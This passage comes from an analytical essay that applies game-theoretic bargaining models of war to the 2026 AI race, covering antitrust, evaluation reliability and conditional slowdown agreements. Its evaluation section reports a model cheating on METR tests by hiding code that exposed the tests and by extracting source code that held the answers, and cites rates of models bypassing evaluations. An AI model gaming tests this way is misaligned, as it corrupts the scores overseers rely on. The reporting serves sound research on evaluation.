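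Sharing technology comes closer to dividing the prize. A leading laboratory could license its models to a competitor, and a leading state could promise others part of the economic gains. Delaney thinks rivals would much prefer such a promise to the risk of nuclear war if they could trust it. States could also divide influence by region, and firms could divide the market by product or type of customer. Patell and Guest discuss a more modest deal in which the United States would promise never to threaten another state's survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. This would limit the loser's losses without dividing the gains.

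A merger is the settlement that fits the models best, because the two owners could divide the merged company's shares in any proportion and neither could easily go back to racing alone. Two laboratories that merged would still be racing against the others, however. States have nothing quite like a merger, although they could set up a joint project.

### What the law lets firms agree

States can negotiate any of these deals, but competition law restricts what firms may agree with each other. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a joint limit on pace raises significant problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, because a court could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exceptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection. The law firm also warns of problems with trade secrets, intellectual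 property and export controls, which would probably affect a deal to share technology the most.

Dividing the market would be riskier still, because US courts normally treat such agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose. A merger would have to clear review by the competition authorities, and its chances are hard to predict. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) says legislators and enforcers are rewriting the rules on notifying mergers, and the European Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years.

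Perhaps the closest thing to a public offer between laboratories came on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. His first step was to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Rivals could learn little from this as an offer in the sense of the war models, because it didn't specify how to divide the prize, and any laboratory, strong or weak, could welcome it without accepting a particular limit on its pace.

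Even so, the exchange led to a lawsuit within a week. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that four subscribers to the companies' products claimed the companies had an illegal agreement, consisting largely of their public statements of 12 September, that would reduce the value of what the subscribers paid for. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. If the courts took the same view, rivals could still reach a common pace through a government rule, but they would be bargaining with the government as well as with each other.

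Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on a joint standards body. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

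US officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested that existing law already allowed some cooperation on safety, and invited labs with concerns to a meeting.

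How antitrust law treats talks between AI companies seems to depend largely on what they discuss. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity is a useful model for sharing technical information about threats, but it does not necessarily cover agreements on pace, output or release dates. A settlement of the race would have to deal with those subjects.

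Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an agreement to slow AI releases. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at the reason the companies give. He thinks the laboratories would have been legally safer presenting slower releases as a side effect of developing safety procedures together. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law already protects such agreements.

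Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they cooperated on exhaust-cleaning technology and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. The case shows that lawful technical cooperation can turn into an unlawful agreement to hold back improvements. The comparison is imperfect because the carmakers agreed to do less to prevent harm, while the laboratories would be slowing down to prevent it. On 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

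This uncertainty affects what firms can learn as well as what they can agree on. In Slantchev's solution, offers and refusals reveal more than battles do. But a laboratory that tells a competitor how much it would be willing to slow down may be providing evidence for a lawsuit, so laboratories have to judge rivals mainly by their results.

### A leader and a laggard

Suppose a leader and a laggard race for a prize worth 1. The leader will win with probability 0.8 if it is the stronger type and 0.6 if it is the weaker type. The leader knows its type, but the laggard thinks the two are equally likely. Racing to the end would cost each side 0.02. This covers the whole remaining race, unlike the cost in Powell's model, which is for a single battle. The cost stays the same throughout the example, and what the racers have already spent does not affect their decisions.

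If the leader is the stronger type, racing is worth 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78 to it, so it will concede at most 0.22. The laggard puts the leader's chance of winning at 0.7, midway between the two possibilities, and its own at 0.3, so after subtracting its cost it demands at least 0.28. The two sides reach no deal, even though a laggard that knew the truth would accept anything above 0.18.

If the leader is the weaker type, it will concede a share of up to 0.42, and both sides would accept any share for the laggard between 0.28 and 0.42. The laggard's ignorance therefore prevents a deal only when the leader is stronger than the laggard thinks.

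Now suppose that in each round the leader either makes a strong release or does not, and that a strong release is twice as likely from the stronger type. Each one doubles the odds that the leader is the stronger type. If $b$ is the probability that the laggard gives to this, the smallest share it will accept is

$$0.4 - 0.2b - 0.02 = 0.38 - 0.2b$$

| Strong releases in a row | Laggard's belief that the leader is the stronger type | Leader's chance of winning, as the laggard sees it | Least the laggard will accept | Most the stronger leader will concede |
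|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 67% | 73% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 80% | 76% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 89% | 78% | 0.20 | 0.22 |

After two strong releases, a deal is possible only at a share of exactly 0.22. After three, the laggard's minimum share is about 0.20, which leaves a small bargaining range.

Progress towards a deal can also reverse. If the stronger type makes a strong release in 60 percent of rounds and the weaker type in 30 percent, a round without one is evidence of weakness. If such a round followed two strong releases, the laggard's belief that the leader is the stronger type would fall back to about 70 percent and its minimum would rise to 0.24, so the deal would no longer be possible. A weaker leader has a 9 percent chance of making two strong releases in a row, in which case the laggard would accept 0.22 from a rival that would have conceded almost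 twice as much.

The example leaves out strategic offers. Suppose the laggard began by asking for 0.30, which a weaker leader would prefer to racing but a stronger one would not. The weaker leader might refuse the offer so as to look stronger, as weak rivals sometimes do in Powell's model. Refusals might lead to a deal after fewer releases, although in Fearon and Jin's model such bluffing can also delay a deal for years. Leaving out strategic offers probably matters less for firms than for states, because antitrust law discourages firms from making them.

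The laggard's shift from 0.28 to 0.20 leads to a settlement only under four assumptions, any of which might fail in the AI race. The laggard must be able to see the leader's results and trust them. It must learn from them about the leader, rather than about the technology both are trying to develop. Continuing the race must cost the racers something, because the bargaining range between even a fully informed laggard and the stronger leader is only as wide as their combined costs. And once they agree on a share, both must be able to stop racing and not start again.

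## Whether the results of the race can be seen and trusted

When an army takes a town, both governments soon know, and as Slantchev noted, a weak army cannot fake a series of such victories. In the AI race, most results are model releases and test scores. A laggard can learn a leader's strength from these results only if it can see them, they are precise enough to tell a strong rival from a weak one, and the leader cannot easily inflate or hide them.

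### What outsiders can see

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but laboratories do not release everything they build. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from the public. OpenAI then released a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described it as similar to Mythos, though slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. Someone who looked only at released models would have thought OpenAI was well ahead in hacking, when the two companies were roughly level.

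Rivals knew that Mythos existed, but they know less about models that a laboratory uses only internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's August risk report, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, had already described the first of them as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

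Anthropic had earlier put its recent progress at 1.7 times the previous rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included these unreleased models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos.

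A delay of a few months matters because the leads in this race are short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Transformer reported that DeepSeek said its open V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so these figures give a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China.

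The three estimates agree fairly well, which suggests that rivals can judge how far apart they are even if they can't say exactly what either side can do. But an estimate based on released models will understate the gap if the leader has a better model it hasn't released. If the leader keeps its best model internal for two or three months, a laggard that thinks it is four months behind may really be six or seven months behind. The leader might also hide its progress on purpose, a strategy the economists Fudenberg and Koh have modelled.

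### How precise the scores are

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR tests a model on a set of software tasks, finds out how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the length of task the model can complete half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, twice the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models but that it was hard to say how much better.

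Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains why the estimates have become so uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The test includes few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them. The best models also solve nearly all the tasks, so the test can show only their minimum strength.

Battles are also noisy, but in the war models enough of them eventually reveal a rival's strength. Repeating a test that is too easy reveals little more, because a model that solved everything the first time will probably do so again. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing harder tests. METR did so in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the resulting post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says in its full title that those capabilities are also getting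 harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgement, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of those evaluations useful.

Some critics doubt that the time horizon measures anything important. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that a computer must be able to score every task, which excludes much open-ended work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on such tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI systems there complete much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply.

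These objections matter less for bargaining than they might seem to. If a test overstated every model's ability equally, a competitor that was behind would misjudge how close anyone was to the prize, but would still know who was ahead. A more serious problem is that tests may overstate some models' abilities more than others', and outsiders often cannot check. Naam, for example, uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

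### How easily a score can mislead

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
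| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

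The choice of rule also affects how the companies compare. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. OpenAI need not have intended its model to cheat, because a model can learn to game tests during training. Some models do it far more often than others. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, found rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Rates on other tests may differ, but with a gap this large, undetected cheating could make the wrong laboratory appear to lead.

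A score can also change without any cheating, because it depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A standard harness makes it easier to compare models from different companies, while a developer's own harness may better reflect what its model can do with that developer's tools. A company that wants to look strong will advertise whichever score is higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores, and investors follow METR's chart closely, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. A laboratory may want to look strong to investors and customers but weaker to regulators, so a rival cannot assume that every score is exaggerated.

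Inflated scores slow the laggard's learning even when it knows they are inflated. In the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, a stronger leader made a strong release in 60 percent of rounds and a weaker one in 30 percent, and two strong releases in a row made a deal possible. Suppose the laggard knows that either type can make half of its ordinary releases look strong. A stronger leader then appears to make a strong release in 80 percent of rounds and a weaker one in 65 percent. Each apparent success now multiplies the odds that the leader is the stronger type by only 1.23 instead of 2, so the laggard needs to see seven in a row before it will accept the same deal.

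### What independent evaluators can add

An outside evaluator could help with all of these problems by testing unreleased models, looking for cheating and using the same methods for every company. But evaluators depend on the companies for access. METR (2026) had 10 business days to run five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

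OpenAI's communications and legal team likewise had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result and understood the review to be a check for confidential information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on nonpublic material, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR seems willing to criticise the companies. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about AI research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Philanthropic donors provide most of METR's funding, though the large AI companies give it free computing credits.

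METR had much better access when it investigated Anthropic later that year. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing capacity, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, so METR could check impressive claims against other evidence. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence and estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

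But before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, because it might have helped other developers move faster. Infobae reported that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Japan had a similar problem in 1904, when it could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing how it planned to win. An evaluator reduces the problem, because a rival that trusts METR can accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence. But a Chinese laboratory, for example, might suspect METR of being too close to Anthropic, and would then have much less reason to change its mind.

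Every company could also publish the same simple measurement. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures showing how the perplexity of its models had improved during the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to publish their figures and suggested using them to help set a common pace. Perplexity depends on the text a model has to predict, so rivals could compare figures only if they agreed on the text and trusted each other not to train on it. The figures also wouldn't reflect anything a model learned later in training.

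### What DeepSeek R1 revealed

DeepSeek's R1 is probably the clearest case of a release that changed beliefs about who was strong. The Chinese laboratory published R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8 percent on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out the previous month. DeepSeek had also reported spending just 5.6 million dollars on the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on.

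Many American investors and officials had assumed that Chinese laboratories were further behind, and that US limits on chip exports would keep them there. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent, cutting its market value by almost 600 billion dollars. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

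Anyone could run R1, so few people disputed that it was a good model, but there was disagreement about what it revealed about DeepSeek. The 5.6 million dollar figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's technical report had stated, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost about 1.6 billion dollars in total. Amodei argued that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was in line with the usual fall in prices. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately in a paper in *Nature* that September, though its training data from the web may have included some of those outputs.

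This dispute matters because a rival's type depends on how it got its result. If DeepSeek could match the best American models for a few million dollars, it could afford many more rounds and might take the lead. If it needed far more money, or learned from American models, it was still good at catching up but would find it harder to get ahead. DeepSeek's estimate in April 2026 that it was three to six months behind is more consistent with the second case. Investors had seen a real result, but may have concluded too much from it within a week.

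### When seeing a rival makes the race more dangerous

Even perfectly reliable results might not calm a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that are competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability $x$, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance is $k = x - s$. State $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

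$$P_i = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. If $m$ is 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time if $m$ is 6, and about 88 percent if $m$ is 20. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - \eta$ to the loser, where $\eta$ measures the enmity between them.

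Suppose enmity is 0.9 and $m$ is so high that the state with the better performance always wins. If the states can see each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.45, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. The laggard could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.05, and winning that way would be worth no more to the laggard than losing. If the lead were smaller, the laggard could overtake more easily, so the leader would have to take more risk to stay ahead.

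If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot adjust its safety level to the size of the gap. In this extreme case, the model's formula gives a safety level of $x/(1+\eta)$, so a leader with a capability of 1 chooses about 0.53 regardless of its rival's capability.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both see both |
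|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 47% | 0% |

Revealing capabilities almost doubles the risk between close rivals and removes it between distant ones. Which effect is larger on average depends mainly on $m$, which measures how decisive a small lead is. If a small lead makes little difference, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and openness is safer because it stops laggards from taking desperate risks. Secrecy is safer if a small lead is decisive, enmity is high and capabilities vary widely enough. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, secrecy becomes safer at $m = 6$.

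The paper illustrates the model with historical cases. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival in space, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

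The fourth case shows what can happen when a weak side makes claims that nobody can check. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster instead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The four cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are a weak test of it.

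It is hard to say how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such a lead to become more decisive as research becomes more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily and accepted greater risks. AI laboratories that expect steady progress from more computing power may be in a similar position. They are also closely matched, so if the comparison holds, better measurement could make their race more dangerous.

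But the model does not allow the rivals to make a deal, on the grounds that the winner may gain so much power that it makes little sense to describe the race as bargaining over shares of a prize. If the rivals can divide the gains, however, they can settle when they discover that the race is close and need not cut corners, so the warning applies most strongly when no settlement is possible.

### When honest evidence raises the risk of war

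In *Learning to Fight* (2015), the political scientist Mark Fey allows the sides to make a deal and still finds that learning can make war more likely. In his model, country 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Country 2 knows the probability $p$ that country 1 would win, but country 1 initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

Suppose war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize. Country 1's best demand is 0.9, which country 2 refuses if $p$ is below 0.8, so the chance of war is 80 percent. Suppose instead that country 1 first sees the result of a skirmish, which it wins with probability $p$. If it loses, it lowers its demand to 0.7, which country 2 refuses only if $p$ is below 0.6. But the defeat also makes low values of $p$ more likely, so the chance of war rises to 84 percent even though country 1 has become more realistic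 and demands less.

A victory would have reduced the chance of war to about 67 percent. Victory and defeat are equally likely beforehand, so Fey's formulas give an average risk of about 76 percent after the skirmish, compared with 80 percent without it. In this example, learning from the skirmish lowers the risk of war on average, even though it raises the risk half the time.

Under these assumptions, one defeat raises the risk of war whenever the two sides' costs add up to less than a quarter of the prize. More evidence does not necessarily remove the problem. Fey proves that for any finite number $k$ of skirmishes, there are costs for which the results have at least a $k/(k+1)$ probability of raising the risk of war, though those costs may have to be very small. With five skirmishes and total costs below about 0.12 of the prize, the probability is at least one in six. The risk falls to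 zero only as the number of skirmishes grows without limit.

The result holds even if nobody lies. It also holds if country 1 can make an earlier offer, because country 2 refuses that offer no matter how weak country 2 is. Less uncertainty would help if country 1's average estimate of its chances stayed the same, but news of a skirmish changes that estimate and therefore its demand. A strong release by a rival could have a similar effect in the AI race. The other side might accept that it is weaker than it thought and still offer too little, especially if it thinks the costs of racing are small.

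### Whether a faster race would be clearer

Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, disagree about whether the race should go faster. One of them, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, argues that the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do or intend. She compares it to the early Cold War, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period, and rivals would be less likely to miscalculate if they could also follow each other's progress. She thinks that once such systems existed, they could help governments predict how their rivals would react in a crisis.

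Kreps assumes that states can see one another's test results, how much computing they use and other signs of progress, but she does not ask them to publish their models. Hardware audits and energy records could provide some of this information, and might later help verify an agreement. She recognises that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not, but thinks rivals could gradually reveal more because none of them wants a catastrophic mistake.

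Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies already cut corners to stay ahead and the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers now often get a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change. He also warns that companies cannot yet stop skilled state attackers from stealing their models, so a leader that moves fast may soon arm a more reckless rival.

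The two also expect very different timetables. Kreps assumes that full artificial general intelligence is 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertain period is long and shortening it is valuable. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, there is much less uncertainty left to avoid, and going faster mostly means less time to test the systems and make them safe.

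Kreps's argument requires the race to become more transparent as it speeds up. Progress was fast in 2026, but METR found models harder to measure, had only 10 business days to test Opus 5.5, and could not publish its best evidence on Anthropic. METR's 11 weeks inside the company show that a laboratory can open up while racing. But the evidence METR had to leave out might have helped rivals race faster, so competition gave Anthropic a reason to keep secret the information that would have let rivals judge its strength.

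## Whether the racers learn about each other or about the technology

Suppose every laboratory published every result. A laggard that saw its rival release an excellent model could conclude that the rival was unusually good at building AI, or that such models were easier to build than expected. In Powell's and Slantchev's models of war, a victory is evidence about the two armies, but much of the news in the AI race is about the technology, which affects the prospects for a deal differently.

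### Three kinds of ignorance

Rivals may hold private information, or they may have the same evidence but start from different priors. They may also share an uncertainty, such as how dangerous a future system will be. One of the main open questions about AI is whether alignment, making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, will be hard.

| Question | Who knows the answer now | Main kind of ignorance | What would help to answer it |
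|---|---|---|---|
| What can a rival's unreleased models do? | The rival | Private information | Inspection, or a demonstration that a weak rival could not give |
| How much cost and risk will a rival accept? | The rival | Private information | Its answers to offers |
| Will alignment prove hard? | Nobody | Shared uncertainty and differing priors | Research, and experience with stronger systems |
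| How large an advantage will the winner gain? | Nobody | Shared uncertainty and differing priors | Experience with stronger systems |

The sorting is rough, because a laboratory with unpublished evidence that its safety methods fail has private information about alignment too. Delaney and the reader who disagreed about the odds of a decisive strategic advantage presumably both relied on public facts, so their disagreement seems to come from different priors.

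If private information is preventing a deal, racing should reveal it slowly and openness should reveal it faster. The contest should last longer the more a rival's possible types differ. Slantchev finds that when the types are almost equally strong, the sides settle immediately or after one round, because a strong rival would gain too little by proving its strength. If the racers' only problem is uncertainty they share, they should settle at once. Differing priors delay a deal only if the racers expect to change each other's minds soon.

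A laggard that cannot tell a strong rival from an easy technology may never learn enough to settle. In the earlier example, two strong releases in a row by the leader were enough for a deal. Now suppose there is an even chance that the technology is easy. If it is, a weaker leader makes strong releases in 60 percent of rounds instead of 30, as often as a stronger leader does. After two strong releases, the laggard should then put the chance that the leader is the stronger type at 62 percent instead of 80.

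Further successes barely help convince the laggard that the leader is strong, because a weaker leader with an easy technology would be just as likely to produce them. Successes alone can never raise the laggard's belief above 67 percent. At that level the laggard still demands a share of 0.25, and the stronger leader will concede only 0.22. The laggard needs other evidence about the technology, such as its own results. If it is competent and its attempts keep failing, the technology is probably hard, and the leader's successes again suggest that the leader is strong.

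### Uncertainty that both sides share

In Slantchev's Proposition 1, neither side knows who will win the next battle, but both know the odds. They settle before fighting it.

Suppose A and B are fighting over four objectives and hold two each. Each wins half the battles, the winner of a battle takes one objective, and a battle costs each side 0.02 of the prize. Leaving out Slantchev's discounting of future gains, the value to A of fighting to the end when it holds $k$ objectives is

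$$W_k = \tfrac{1}{2}W_{k+1} + \tfrac{1}{2}W_{k-1} - 0.02$$

A war from this position would last four battles on average, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42 to each side. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.42 and 0.58. If A won the first battle, its chance of winning the war would rise to 75 percent and it could ask for about 0.75. If it lost, it could expect about 0.25. The average is 0.5, which A can have today without the losses of a battle. In Slantchev's solution, the side that moves first offers the other just enough to make it indifferent between accepting and fighting one round and then making its own offer.

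The result depends on both sides caring only about the final division. Slantchev mentions an earlier model by Alastair Smith in which both sides sometimes prefer to fight, and attributes the difference to Smith's assumption that they value their military position for its own sake. A laboratory that wanted to be first, regardless of what it gained from winning, might also refuse a reasonable deal.

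Shared uncertainty about danger can make a deal easier. Suppose two racers are equally likely to win a prize worth 1, each loses 0.02 by racing, and both believe the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves them with nothing. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.38 to each, so each would accept a deal worth at least that much. Without the danger, each would require 0.48. If a deal would remove the danger, there is a wider range of terms both would accept, and they can agree without finding out whether the disaster would have happened.

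### Waiting for evidence

Slowing down, however, postpones the benefits of AI. In *Waiting to Persuade*, the economist Muhamet Yildiz points to models of "efficient delays", in which the size of the prize varies randomly and both parties do better to wait for a larger one. He also mentions a model in which parties delay for a long time because they can wait for news before answering an offer.

Suppose two evenly matched racers think there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, racing to the end destroys the prize. If it is easy, racing to the end gives each of them 0.5 on average. Slowing down now is safe in either case, but delaying the benefits reduces each racer's payoff from 0.5 to 0.45. That is still better than racing to the end, which gives each an expected 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If one more year of racing would reveal whether alignment is hard, they could race for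 that year and slow down only if it is. Each could then expect 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.49, so racing for another year before deciding is best.

That calculation treats the year of waiting as safe. If alignment is hard and the disaster happens during the year with probability $q$, waiting is worth $0.49 - 0.09q$. Slowing down at once is better if $q$ is above about 44 percent. The case for waiting therefore depends on warning signs appearing before the disaster.

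### Whether conditional agreements solve the problem

The racers can make a deal before the evidence arrives. In a conditional, or if-then, agreement, they would promise now to slow down if an agreed test showed that alignment was hard, and to carry on if it did not. In the example, this agreement is worth the same 0.49 to each of them, and they would not have to start negotiating after the bad news arrived.

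Conditional terms also help if the news might favour one side. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, racing would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and a coming discovery will raise one side's chance of winning to 80 percent. Each side is equally likely to be the one favoured. If they agree on a fixed even split, the favoured side will want to abandon it, because racing will then be worth 0.7 to that side. They could instead agree that the favoured side will get 0.8 and the other 0.2. Each still expects 0.5 today, and neither will gain by leaving the deal later. Slantchev avoids this problem by assuming that an accepted settlement is final.

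Differing priors can make conditional terms more attractive. Suppose one laboratory thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a test will reveal serious danger, and another puts it at 10 percent. The second laboratory would expect to give up little by promising to slow down if the test reveals danger, because it doubts that it will ever have to. The first would get a limit that it expects to need, so they could sign without resolving their disagreement.

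The same promise is much less attractive when a laboratory has private information. If it has secretly run the test, it knows whether it will have to slow down, so its eagerness to sign should worry the others. *The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay 2005) cites a paper on such agreements, "Don't Bet on It", by James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos.

The parties also need a test that none of them can manipulate and whose result they will all accept. Suppose they had agreed to slow down once any model reached a time horizon of 50 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have been above or below that limit depending on how METR scored its cheating, so the agreement would have to specify the scoring rule as well as the limit.

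The racers might also agree on a score but disagree about what it implies. METR (2025) found significant disagreement over how to interpret measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. Some people expected automating this research to transform the economy, while others doubted that the effects would be so dramatic. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical results. An if-then agreement should therefore name an observable result, such as a score on a specified test, rather than a conclusion such as "dangerous AI".

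Conditional agreements are thus a good way to handle shared uncertainty, and a promising way to handle differing priors, if a suitable test exists. Some existing conditions work in the opposite direction, such as clauses in safety policies that let laboratories relax their safeguards if competitors do.

### Battles between rivals with differing priors

*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models two nations that start with different beliefs about which would win a fight to the finish, though neither has secret evidence. The war is a random walk in which each battle moves its winner one step closer to victory. According to Slantchev's summary of an earlier version, each costly battle also gives both sides the same new evidence, so their disagreement gradually disappears, and they settle once both expect a stalemate.

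A simple learning rule shows how this could work. Suppose A and B each start out as confident as if they had already won seven of ten battles, so each puts its chance of winning the next one at 70 percent. If each then wins five of the next ten, each has a combined record of 12 wins in 20 and lowers its estimate to 60 percent. The two estimates now add up to 120 percent instead of 140. If A had won all ten, A's estimate would be 85 percent and B's would be 35 percent, which also add up to 120. The results affect how confident each side ends up, but the disagreement shrinks by the same amount either way.

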